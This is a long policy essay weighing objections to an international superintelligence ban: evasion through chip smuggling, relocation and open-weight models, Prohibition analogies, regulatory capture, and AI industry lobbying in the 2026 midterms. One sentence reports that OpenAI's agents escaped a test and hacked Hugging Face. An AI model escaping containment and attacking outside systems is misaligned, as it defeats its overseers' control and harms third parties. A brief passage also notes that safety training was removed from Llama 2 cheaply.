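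The advocates have a good answer for a company or a weak state with few chips, but not for a nuclear-armed great power whose leader dismisses the danger and which has the data centers to finish building a superintelligence in weeks. President Trump's public remarks suggest that such a leader is a realistic possibility, in which case other countries would have to deter the United States. They also couldn't bomb or seize a secret data center without knowing where it was, even if they had strong evidence that it existed.

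## Would a ban drive development underground or abroad?

Enforcers can act only against violators they can find and reach, and some critics expect a ban to make more developers hide or move abroad. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) argues that if the West banned superintelligence, research would "simply migrate to less-regulated corners of the globe". It predicts that China would speed up, North Korea or Iran would start covert programs, and criminals would build black-market versions from leaked code.

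This objection combines three predictions: people would continue the work in secret, they would move it to countries that allowed it, and those who continued would be less careful than those who stopped. Any of these could be true without the others. A company that moved to a permissive country would not need to hide, and a secret government laboratory might be more careful than a company racing its competitors.

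### What Prohibition did to drinking

From 1920 to 1933 the US Constitution prohibited making, transporting and selling alcoholic drinks, though not drinking them. Illegal sales went unrecorded, so Miron and Zwiebel (1991), in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated consumption from mortality, mental health and crime statistics. They found that consumption fell at first to about 30 percent of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose over the next several years to 60 or 70 percent. It hardly changed when Prohibition ended, and took about another decade to return to its pre-Prohibition level.

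The law probably didn't cause all of the initial fall. Mark Thornton points out in an analysis for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that drinking had been declining since 1910 and reached its lowest point during the depression of 1921. He also cites an older estimate that purchases fell by only about 20 percent between 1911–14 and 1927–30.

Miron later became more skeptical. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron 1999) concluded that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. Perhaps the ban made alcohol more attractive, or bootleggers avoided so much tax and regulation that their prices didn't rise much. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron 2003) then found that national Prohibition reduced cirrhosis, a liver disease often caused by heavy drinking, by about 10 to 20 percent. Economists still disagree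 about the size of the effect, but none of these estimates suggests that most drinkers stopped for good.

The recovery in alcohol consumption that Miron and Zwiebel found during Prohibition should worry advocates of a superintelligence ban more than the average does. Bootleggers needed time to build stills, find routes and bribe officials. A ban on AI might also look most successful in its first years, before violators learned how to evade it.

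### The iron law of prohibition

Some drug researchers argue that bans also make the forbidden product stronger. A smuggler who risks prison for each truckload wants to fit as many doses into it as possible, so he prefers whiskey to beer. Richard Cowan, an American campaigner for legal cannabis, called this the "iron law of prohibition" in 1986.

Prohibition is the standard example. According to a Cato Institute op-ed, the price of beer rose by more than 700 percent and that of spirits by 270 percent, so spirits cost less than half as much relative to beer as they had before. Spirits and fortified wines went from 40 percent of alcohol consumption to almost 90 percent, and people returned to beer and ordinary wine after the ban ended. Some public health researchers give the same explanation for the recent American shift from heroin to fentanyl, which is much more potent by weight.

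However, Undark (2023) reports that the evidence for a general law is mixed. Keith Humphreys, a Stanford psychiatry professor, points out that cannabis has also become more potent where it is legal. Potency can rise because customers want it or producers get better at making it, so a rise under a ban doesn't prove that the ban caused it.

For AI, the equivalent of whiskey would be a training method that gets more capability from fewer chips. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, accept a version of this argument, although they work for ControlAI and want superintelligence banned. They expect that if the United States merely stopped companies from building data centers, the companies would put more money into better algorithms. They cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, that training GPT-2, an early language model, may have cost about $43,000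 originally, while training an equivalent model now costs about $73. (Cheaper hardware accounts for part of that.)

But Humphreys's point applies here too, because companies made that progress legally, to save money on training. A ban on data centers alone might encourage them to economize further, but MIRI's draft would also restrict the research that makes training cheaper. Another weakness of the analogy is that a secret AI laboratory would have to invent its product, whereas bootleggers and drug dealers only had to switch to one that already existed. People had been distilling spirits for centuries before Prohibition, and chemists had known how to make fentanyl since about 1960.

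### How similar are alcohol and superintelligence?

| | Alcohol in the 1920s | Fentanyl | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | Tens of millions of drinkers | Millions of users | The few companies and governments that could pay for a project |
| Production | Cheap, and possible in a kitchen | Cheap, and possible in a small laboratory | Probably a large data center with present methods |
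| Inputs | Sugar, grain and fruit from any shop | Chemicals from many suppliers | AI chips from fewer than 20 advanced factories |
| Skills | Little, with well-known recipes | Some chemistry | A team of specialists, using methods nobody has yet found |
| Effect of one success | A few more people drink | A few more people use the drug, and some may die | The whole ban may fail |

The first four rows favor the advocates. Prohibition agents were trying to stop a product that millions of people wanted every week and almost anybody could make. If a superintelligence ban left current chatbots legal, most people would have no reason to buy on the black market. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that few people would notice the ban, since "it's just that ChatGPT wouldn't change quite so often." That may underestimate demand for better models among businesses and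 scientists, but those customers would have trouble using an illegal model openly.

Demand could be strong even with few buyers, because one government might spend billions of dollars on a secret project. The rows on production and skills could also change as algorithms improve and AI systems do more of the research.

The last row counts against the advocates. If Prohibition had permanently cut drinking by 70 percent, its supporters could have called it a success, because each person who drank less would have benefited regardless of what others did. A superintelligence ban that stopped 70 percent of projects might still fail completely, because the advocates believe a single superintelligence could kill everyone.

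The danger from projects that evade a ban depends on how likely each one is to succeed. Suppose that without a ban, ten projects would try to build superintelligence, each with an independent 10 percent chance of success over some period. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 percent. If a ban stops seven of them, that chance falls to 27 percent. But if each project has a 50 percent chance, the same ban lowers the overall chance only from 99.9 to 87.5 percent. These numbers are invented, and they assume that a violator is as likely to succeed as a legal company. If hiding cut each remaining project's chance from 10 percent to 2 percent, the overall chance would be about 6 percent. So making every illegal project slow and difficult may do as much good as reducing the number of projects.

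### The black market in AI chips

AI chip smuggling is a much closer comparison than alcohol, because a secret project would need the same chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have built a large business evading the restrictions.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate amounts to about a third of China's computing power and 3 percent of the world's, and would fill more than 41,000 of the 16-chip clusters that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored.

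Epoch AI reached this number in two ways. It added up the chips in public indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then lowered that total for allegations that might be false or exaggerated and raised it for undiscovered cases. It also estimated how many dealers were selling smuggled chips inside China and how much each sold. The two methods gave roughly similar medians of 530,000 and 700,000. But the adjustment for undiscovered cases is largely guesswork. Epoch AI assumed that investigators had probably detected about a quarter of the smuggling, partly because detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud are in that range, and allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent.

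An earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, CNAS (2025), estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

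Until recently an exporter didn't need a license to send these chips to Malaysia or Singapore, so a smuggler could name a customer there and then forward the shipment to China. Prosecutors say that Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, moved more than $300 million of hardware this way. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), his indictment describes 27 servers that he shipped to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged accomplice told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had been sent on to China.

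Other cases involve people inside the industry. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that a broker in the case has pleaded guilty, while the company's co-founder denies the charges. In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that the prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager the scheme's "central figure". Such servers normally hold eight chips each, so the case involved about 1,000 chips. Together, they could exceed MIRI's training limit in less than a month.

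The American government has become more active, and by November 17, 2026, the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. But investigations are slow. Officials began looking into Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, in 2024, and more than two years later they had announced no charges against it. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Under Epoch AI's estimate, it is possible that none of the roughly 50,000 missing chips reached China. Counting the chips revealed that some were missing, as it should under a ban, but didn't show where they had gone.

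Smuggling on this scale shows that even expensive, specialized chips can be moved illegally. It is weaker evidence that a worldwide ban would fail, because the United States enforces its export controls without the help of the country receiving the chips. Selling the chips isn't a crime in China, and some buyers have hardly tried to hide. One smuggler told reporters that his $120 million order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found restricted chips listed in the Chinese government's purchasing records. If China joined a ban, its police could arrest the dealers and its officials could search those records for restricted chips.

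Export controls also had a more modest goal than a ban would. They were meant to keep China behind, and to some extent they probably have. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. A ban would aim to leave a violator with none. Smuggled chips have sometimes sold in China for about twice the manufacturer's price, which wouldn't discourage a government that wanted superintelligence. That doubling is also far below the hundredfold increase in difficulty that Scher and Thiergart want from verification.

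Chips already smuggled into China would still be there when a ban began. Since their owners broke American law rather than Chinese law, Beijing could probably persuade many of them to register the hardware by promising not to punish them. But if Beijing wanted a hidden stock for itself, it could use these chips, which have no reliable paperwork for inspectors to follow.

### Moving to another country

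For several years, AI companies could avoid American chip restrictions without moving any chips, by sending their data to a country where the chips were legal. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the results home, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation described by Fortune (2025). Other reports say that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, have also trained models abroad. The United States did not restrict this until November 2026. The new rule requires licenses for chips in large foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies, with a threshold of roughly 760 H100s, MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe* reports. It also extends licensing to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries.

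When China banned another use of computing, bitcoin mining, in mid-2021, the work moved both abroad and underground. Miners use specialized chips to perform the calculations that secure the currency. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance recorded China's share of the world's mining falling from nearly half to zero that summer, as miners shipped their machines to the United States, Kazakhstan and elsewhere. By September the recorded share was back above 20 percent, and the Cambridge researchers concluded that a lot of mining was continuing in secret. Frontier AI development would be harder to hide, because chips that train a large model have to work together, while a mining machine can earn money on its own in a garage. But companies would have at least as much reason to move it abroad.

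Leahy and Alfour accept that a purely American limit on data centers would send development abroad, perhaps to the United Arab Emirates or China. They want restrictions on chips and existing AI systems to take effect only after enough countries agree to them, so that companies have few places to go. But they think each country should outlaw superintelligence immediately, with or without an agreement, because nobody could control it.

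Their distinction exposes a weakness in the American bill, which could pause advanced AI before any other country did. A company subject to the pause would have a strong reason to expand in a country without one. In *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake*, Daniel Castro (2025) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, makes a broader version of this objection, warning that countries that restrict inquiry fall behind. This is plausible if one country acts alone, but a ban that covered every country with enough chips would leave no legal competitor to fall behind.

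Researchers can move more easily than data centers. Leahy and Alfour mention that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started a company with an office in Israel, that Yann LeCun left Meta to start one in France, and that several researchers from American laboratories have gone to work in China. These examples don't show that regulation drives people away, because the United States had imposed few rules on AI development and people also change countries for money, family or independence. Biology offers better evidence. In 2001 Roger Pedersen, a leading stem cell scientist, moved from California to Cambridge, England, while President Bush was deciding how far to restrict federal funding for embryonic stem cell research. He went because Britain welcomed the work, but few of his American colleagues followed.

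The risk that researchers would relocate is a serious objection to a ban in one country but a much weaker one to a worldwide ban. Researchers who move still need chips, which a coalition could refuse to sell to a permissive country.

### Models that are already public

Some of the material for an underground project is already public and cannot be recalled. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to a language model called LLaMA. About a week later somebody posted its parameters online, and people have been copying them ever since. Developers have since deliberately published much stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1. Its 671 billion parameters take up about 700 gigabytes at their normal precision, so they fit on an ordinary external hard drive. A government could order websites to remove such files but could not find every copy.

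Running R1 takes more equipment than storing it, but the model would fit in the memory of 16 H100s, so people could run it on a cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored.

Owners can also modify a published model. In 2023, Simon Lermen and two colleagues removed most of the safety training from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model with one GPU and less than $200. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed would take about six months to reach the post-training limit in MIRI's companion draft, and a small group could change a model a great deal before reaching that limit.

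None of these models is superintelligent, and modifying them on a small cluster with current methods is unlikely to make them so. They matter because a violator can start from the best published model without paying for its pre-training, even if the ban would have prohibited that training. A ban could stop companies from publishing stronger models, but it couldn't take back those released before it began, so each year of delay gives future violators a better starting point.

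### Would only the reckless continue?

A ban would have the most effect on people inclined to obey it, and they may also be the people most worried about safety. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that some people in the AI industry openly say AI should replace humanity, and that they might continue regardless of what others thought. The Mindplex critic calls creating superintelligent "mind children" a cosmic duty, and ends one passage with "full speed ahead, and the universe will provide." He doesn't say he would break the law, but researchers who shared his view would have less reason than most to stop.

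Secrecy could make a violator more dangerous in other ways. A hidden laboratory can't invite outside experts to test its model, and it may skip tests to save time if it expects a raid. Something similar happened during Prohibition, when manufacturers of Jamaica ginger, a medicine people drank for its alcohol, added an industrial chemical to get it past government tests. The chemical left thousands of Americans partly paralyzed in 1930.

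Secret government programs have had accidents too. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which had no routine inspections, and secretly expanded its weapons program. In 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax that killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed tainted meat.

The case of the Chinese scientist He Jiankui supports both sides. In 2018 he announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, although most experts considered the technique too risky. Critics found his work careless, which fits the argument about recklessness. But a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and no other scientist announced a similar birth in the next few years. If a disaster would have taken several attempts, stopping the imitators mattered a great deal.

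Whether recklessness outweighs the benefit of fewer projects depends on how much more dangerous violators are than the companies that would build superintelligence legally. In the earlier example, a ban lowered the chance that anyone succeeded from 65 to 27 percent. Leaving aside any risks from enforcement, that ban would increase the danger only if a violator's superintelligence were more than about 2.4 times as likely to cause a catastrophe as a legal company's.

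If legal companies had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe with a finished superintelligence, violators with a 30 percent chance would make the ban harmful. But if the legal companies' chance were above about 42 percent, no violator could make the ban harmful, because the violator's chance would have to be more than 2.4 times as high, which is over 100 percent. The argument about recklessness is therefore most convincing to people who trust today's companies to build superintelligence fairly safely. Most advocates of the ban don't, and OpenAI's agents had already escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face while the company was operating legally.

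The Mindplex critic thinks only a good superintelligence could protect against a bad one, by detecting and neutralizing it. A ban would prevent responsible developers from building that defense. This would be a strong objection if those developers knew how to make a superintelligence good. If they don't, the one they build may be as dangerous as the one it is meant to stop, and allowing them to continue adds projects that could end in catastrophe.

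## Would a ban protect today's leading AI companies?

Some critics suspect that sincere campaigners against dangerous AI are asking for rules that would mainly benefit today's leading AI companies. They see the campaign as an example of what the economist Bruce Yandle called "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983, his phrase for the odd alliances behind some laws. Baptists support a ban on Sunday liquor sales because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support it because it stops legal sellers from competing with them that day.

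### How a rule becomes a moat

In his classic paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation usually "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit." A rule that adds a few cents to a price costs each customer too little to notice but may be worth millions to each producer, so producers do most of the lobbying. Economists call the result regulatory capture. It may give an industry a regulatory moat, a rule that makes it harder for rivals to enter or catch up.

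Licenses can protect existing companies from new competitors. In 1938 Congress required airlines to hold federal certificates for interstate routes and gave certificates to the companies already flying. Stigler pointed out that more than thirty years later, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new major airline start. The board also controlled fares, so the existing airlines couldn't easily undercut one another.

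An industry may also want the government to suppress a cheaper substitute. Stigler's example was butter producers, who wanted to keep margarine off the market. Congress began taxing margarine in 1886, and a few states made manufacturers dye it pink. For the AI industry, the cheaper substitute is the open-weight model, which anyone with suitable chips can run without paying its developer.

A rule that applies equally to all companies can still favor big ones if complying costs every company the same amount. Suppose testing, audits and lawyers cost every AI developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales, but half the revenue of one with $40 million. The European Union's data protection law seems to have had a similar effect when it came into force in 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites soon used about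 15 percent fewer outside technology vendors, and that the vendor market became about 17 percent more concentrated.

Legislators can reduce the advantage that regulation gives leading AI companies. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes the Frontier Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026 that would scale audits to a developer's revenue and resources.

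### Critics who expect capture

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's idea to AI in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". In October 2025, David Sacks, another venture capitalist and then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Both men have invested in technology startups, so they have their own interests in how the government regulates AI.

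In September 2026, after several company leaders had called for slower development, Sacks still doubted that the companies' motives were "purely altruistic" and told them to "go ahead and pace the frontier" themselves, according to The Independent News' *Trump dismisses AI safety concerns as ‘hoax’*.

Some people who want regulation have a similar worry. Evan Greer directs Fight for the Future, a nonprofit that distrusts the large technology companies. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *'Whoever wins AI, wins!' Trump warns 'traitors and leakers' to 'beware'*, she asked lawmakers to address AI's harms "without undermining open source models or entrenching the largest players." MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’* reports that Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology also warned against entrenchment while supporting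 industry-wide safety norms.

These critics were discussing general safety rules or an industry-led slowdown, not a ban. Sanders presents his bill as a measure against the leading companies. He said Congress could not let "a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. But a law can favor companies that had no part in writing it, so the bill could still protect them despite his intentions.

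The advocates' better reply is that a license lets its holder sell something that others can't, whereas under a flat prohibition nobody can sell a superintelligence. Fortune (2026) reported that private investors valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion in June 2026. If they wanted a 10 percent annual return and expected no growth, OpenAI would need to make about $85 billion in profit every year to justify that price. They were presumably counting on much better models. If a ban froze OpenAI's products and the company earned $10 billion a year from them indefinitely, it would be worth about $100 billion, and its investors would have lost nearly nine-tenths of their money.

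A ban might still suit a leading company that expected its rivals to overtake it, but the leading companies as a group would give up an enormous amount.

Trump has made a similar point, though he wasn't defending a ban. On September 14, 2026, he rejected the executives' calls for a slowdown and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that, "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* reports that he meant this as an attack on their business judgment. If strict rules would ruin the leaders, the rules could hardly be a scheme to enrich them. Trump gave no figures, so his remark is weak evidence about what would happen to the companies, but it shows that opponents of regulation disagree about whom it would hurt. He and Sacks could both be right if a mild slowdown protected the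 leading companies and a strict one ruined them.

The Los Angeles Times reports that several current employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the American bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems. These employees would probably lose money under a ban, because AI companies often pay their staff partly in shares, which would become less valuable. Their support is some evidence that the bill isn't a plot by the industry, but a law can have sincere supporters and still favor established companies.

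### What happens to existing models

One answer to Trump's question is that industry leaders have sometimes supported strict regulation that spared their existing products. In 2009 Congress put tobacco under the control of the Food and Drug Administration. Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, supported the law, while its main American rivals opposed it and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Cigarettes that had been on sale in February 2007 needed no new approval, an exemption lawyers call grandfathering, but later ones generally did.

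MIRI's draft would allow existing AI models to stay in use. Scher writes that OpenAI and Anthropic would have to stop their frontier research but could still "serve existing models", which means running them for customers. A newcomer could not train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times that limit, to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. xAI could therefore keep selling Grok 4, but no new company could legally train a model with that much compute.

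Few companies can now afford a training run the size of Grok 4's. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40 percent of its peak speed, such a run costs about $700 million, while one at MIRI's limit costs about $1.4 million. Most startups could not afford the larger run even without a ban. The ban would mainly keep out rich companies and governments that have not yet caught up, because they can pay for such a run today but could not legally do it under the limit.

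Better methods would eventually let a newcomer match Grok 4 within the limit. If the computing requirement fell threefold each year, that would take about 5.7 years from Grok 4's release. If the ban's research restrictions slowed progress to a tenth of that rate, it would take about 57 years. So the more effectively the ban slowed research, the longer the leading companies would keep their advantage. Inspectors would also reject new methods in the medium-sized runs that the draft allows, so a startup that invented a more efficient way to train a general-purpose model might not be able to use it.

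The advocates' point about lost valuations doesn't fully answer this objection, because companies worth less than investors now expect could still be much better protected from competitors. Even an outright ban can help a company that sells the best legal substitute. DuPont, the largest maker of the ozone-destroying chemicals that the Montreal Protocol later restricted, dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986. Historians disagree about its motives, but DuPont was in a good position to make the replacements. Under a superintelligence ban, the substitute for a forbidden model would be the best existing model, which today's leaders own.

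How much they could charge for it is less clear. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and several Chinese companies would all have grandfathered models, so customers could threaten to switch to get lower prices. The airlines that Stigler described had a regulator to prevent price cuts, but MIRI's draft does not propose one for AI companies. Customers could also use published models, which by the LessWrong estimate are only six to eight months behind the leading closed ones. A company that rented chips in a monitored data center could run one without training anything.

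Competition would probably weaken over time, though. If one of the leading companies failed or merged with another, no newcomer could train a replacement. The gap between the best closed models and the best published ones might also become permanent. A six-month lead matters little when the next model is six months away, but customers might pay a lot for it if nothing better was coming.

The American bill gives existing models less protection. It wouldn't automatically prohibit today's chatbots, Tom's Guide reports, but the new department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative. The bill would also ban models with precursor characteristics, which the leading companies' newest models are the most likely to have. Those companies could therefore lose products already on sale, while a smaller firm could keep selling a weaker chatbot.

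### Who would gain and who would lose

The table compares MIRI's draft with the American bill's pause followed by federal approval, and with a licensing regime that lets development continue.

| | Flat ban | Pause, then federal approval | Licensing without a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratories | Lose future models, but keep selling existing ones with no new rivals at that scale | Lose sales of new models during the pause, but may gain from costly approvals afterwards | Probably gain, because they can afford licenses |
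| Smaller firms | Can build on existing models, but cannot catch up by training large ones | Free below the threshold, but may run out of money above it | Free below the threshold, but face high costs above it |
| Open-weight developers | Can keep distributing old models, but cannot train much stronger ones | May struggle to get approval to publish | May be unable to meet the license's conditions |
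| Chip makers | Lose sales for large training runs and upgrades | Lose some sales for as long as the pause lasts | Little change |
| Users | Keep current tools, but lose better and cheaper ones | Wait longer for better tools | Get better tools, perhaps from fewer companies |

A leading laboratory that cared only about profit would probably like licensing best and a flat ban least. This order fits Stigler's theory and suggests that critics are right to apply the capture argument to licenses. But a ban would hurt some leading laboratories more than others. Google has large profits from search and advertising, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on AI sales and on investors' hopes for future models.

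The effect on smaller firms depends heavily on the threshold. At the same rental price, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the trigger for the American bill's pause, would cost about $14 million. If licensing began at 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in S.2938, a company could spend about $140 million on a run before it needed permission. A higher threshold restricts startups less, but it also leaves more dangerous work unregulated if small runs can produce dangerous models. MIRI's limit is the lowest of these and restricts potential competitors the most.

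A pause would be especially hard on a company that had raised money to build its first large model but had nothing to sell yet. An established laboratory could support itself by selling its existing products while the new department wrote its rules. After the pause, large companies could more easily pay the lawyers and safety specialists needed to win approval.

Federal approval would also give officials a lot of discretion. Blaze Media's opinion article *Bern notice* warns that politics could influence a cabinet department that decided which advanced systems may proceed. It accepts that advanced AI could be dangerous but objects to concentrating so much power in Washington. Companies would have good reason to court those officials. MIRI's absolute limit leaves officials less to decide, but companies could still lobby them to raise the limit, approve smaller runs or classify a model as a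 permitted specialized application.

Even rules that look mild could hurt open-weight developers. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that WLRN also describes, would require developers of advanced systems to keep a way of shutting them down. OpenAI can shut down a model that runs on computers it controls, but a developer that publishes its model's parameters can't shut down the copies other people have downloaded. If the requirement covered those copies, it would effectively prohibit publishing advanced models. That may be justified on safety grounds, but it would also remove the leading companies' cheapest competition.

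Chip makers would gain little from protecting the leading laboratories from competition, because they want as many customers as possible. Under a ban they could still sell chips for running existing models, but the ban would also restrict research on better AI chips, so customers would have less reason to replace the ones they had. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has called the risks of AI overblown, Business Standard reports. Self-interest could explain why he does not support regulation, just as it could explain why some laboratories do.

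Users would lose future improvements and some of the price cuts they are used to, since those cuts came partly from competition and better methods, and a ban would restrict both. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement would give up beneficial capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

### Keeping the models without the moat

Governments have limited this sort of advantage before. One method is compulsory licensing, which requires the owner of an invention to let competitors use it on terms the government controls. In 1956 AT&T, which then ran most of the American telephone system, settled an antitrust case partly by making nearly 8,000 patents available for free. A government could similarly make AI companies share the parameters of their grandfathered models. But each new copy would give thieves another chance to steal the model, and someone who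 obtained the parameters could remove its safety training.

An access requirement would be safer. The owner would keep the parameters in a monitored data center but would have to sell competing firms use of the model on the same terms its own products get. A startup could then build a legal or medical service on the best existing model without fear that the owner would cut it off.

Governments could also limit what the owner charged. Price rules usually work badly in an industry whose products change every few months, because regulators can't keep up with costs. During a long halt the models would hardly change, so regulating their price would be more like regulating electricity prices. Competition authorities could also block mergers between the companies with the best models, since no newcomer could replace a lost competitor.

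The sponsors' one-page summary of the American bill and their announcements of it include no compulsory licensing, price rules or access requirements for competitors. The main provisions that Scher and colleagues set out for their agreement include none either. They would offer access to AI infrastructure to reluctant countries, not to startups competing with OpenAI.

Sanders has proposed another remedy in a separate bill, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. Fortune reports that it would make AI companies transfer 50 percent of their equity to the government, along with voting shares and board seats, and that the revenue would fund cash payments and public goods. Sacks called the proposal a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization (Ma 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). The bill would give the public a share of any profits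 from reduced competition but would not help competitors enter the market. It might make capture worse, because a government that owned half of the leading companies would earn more when they faced less competition.

Destroying the most capable existing models would remove most of the leading companies' advantage. The LessWrong post on breakout time tentatively recommends this for security reasons, but people would lose tools they already rely on. The companies' protection is a side effect of MIRI's choice to leave existing models in use. An access requirement or a price rule would reduce that protection without taking the models away from users or permitting any new training.

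## Can a ban be passed against the AI industry's money?

Many critics think no legislature will pass a ban on superintelligence, because so much wealth and economic growth now depend on AI. Companies have built data centers expecting each model to lead to a better one. If the next step became illegal, they would have to write off part of that investment, and the loss would spread to shareholders, suppliers, builders and pension savers. On this view, a ban could fail to pass even if its advocates won every argument about safety and verification.

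### How much depends on better models

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest a combined $725 billion or so in 2026, according to a Financial Times tally based on their first-quarter results. That is 77 percent more than the year before and equals more than 2 percent of US GDP, although the companies spend some of it abroad.

The leading laboratories also have large and fast-growing sales. Unnamed sources told Axios in September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, and a source told Reuters that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Investors value both companies at many times their revenue. Bloomberg reported in September that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on November 19, which UA.News' *A six-week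 pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) calls the largest initial public offering in history.

The best-known estimates of AI's weight in the economy date from 2025. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American economic growth in the first half of that year. That figure overstates AI's contribution because the category includes ordinary software, and because much of the equipment was imported, which reduces its net effect on growth. Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan estimated that AI-related shares had produced 75 percent of the returns of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

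A ban would leave most of today's products on sale but prevent the future models that investors are paying for. The four companies' planned investment for 2026 is more than five times the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Cloud customers and advertisers pay for some of it, but much of the rest makes sense only if people soon spend far more on AI than they do now.

The critics are therefore right that the stake is enormous. They also have to show that it decides how legislators vote.

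### What the money bought in 2026

American companies must report what they spend on federal lobbying. In 2024 Meta reported about $24 million, on issues ranging from privacy to taxes, and OpenAI reported less than $2 million. OpenAI has spent more since, but both companies' lobbying spending is small for their size.

The industry has put much more into elections, mainly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of these committees fought each other over AI in the 2026 midterms. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the totals for each.

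| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Backers | Venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and others | Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and others |
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |
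| Race for New York's 12th district | $8 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for Bores |

Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost the Democratic primary in June. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found from Federal Election Commission records that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on this race. The networks' own figures for the race are slightly higher. A state legislator considering a strict AI bill could reasonably take Bores's defeat as a warning.

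But the victory also hurt the winners. Brockman had given Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give another $25 million, but backed out after many OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not donate again. Sledge found that by late October, only 5 percent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts told him that the committees seemed to have realized how unpopular AI had become.

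The win rates in the table are therefore weak evidence of influence. Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, who would probably have won anyway. White's *Election results* tracks the AI and cryptocurrency industries' committees together. In primaries for 88 seats, the committees got the result they wanted in 80, but 28 percent of their spending went to the losing side, which suggests that they did worse in expensive races.

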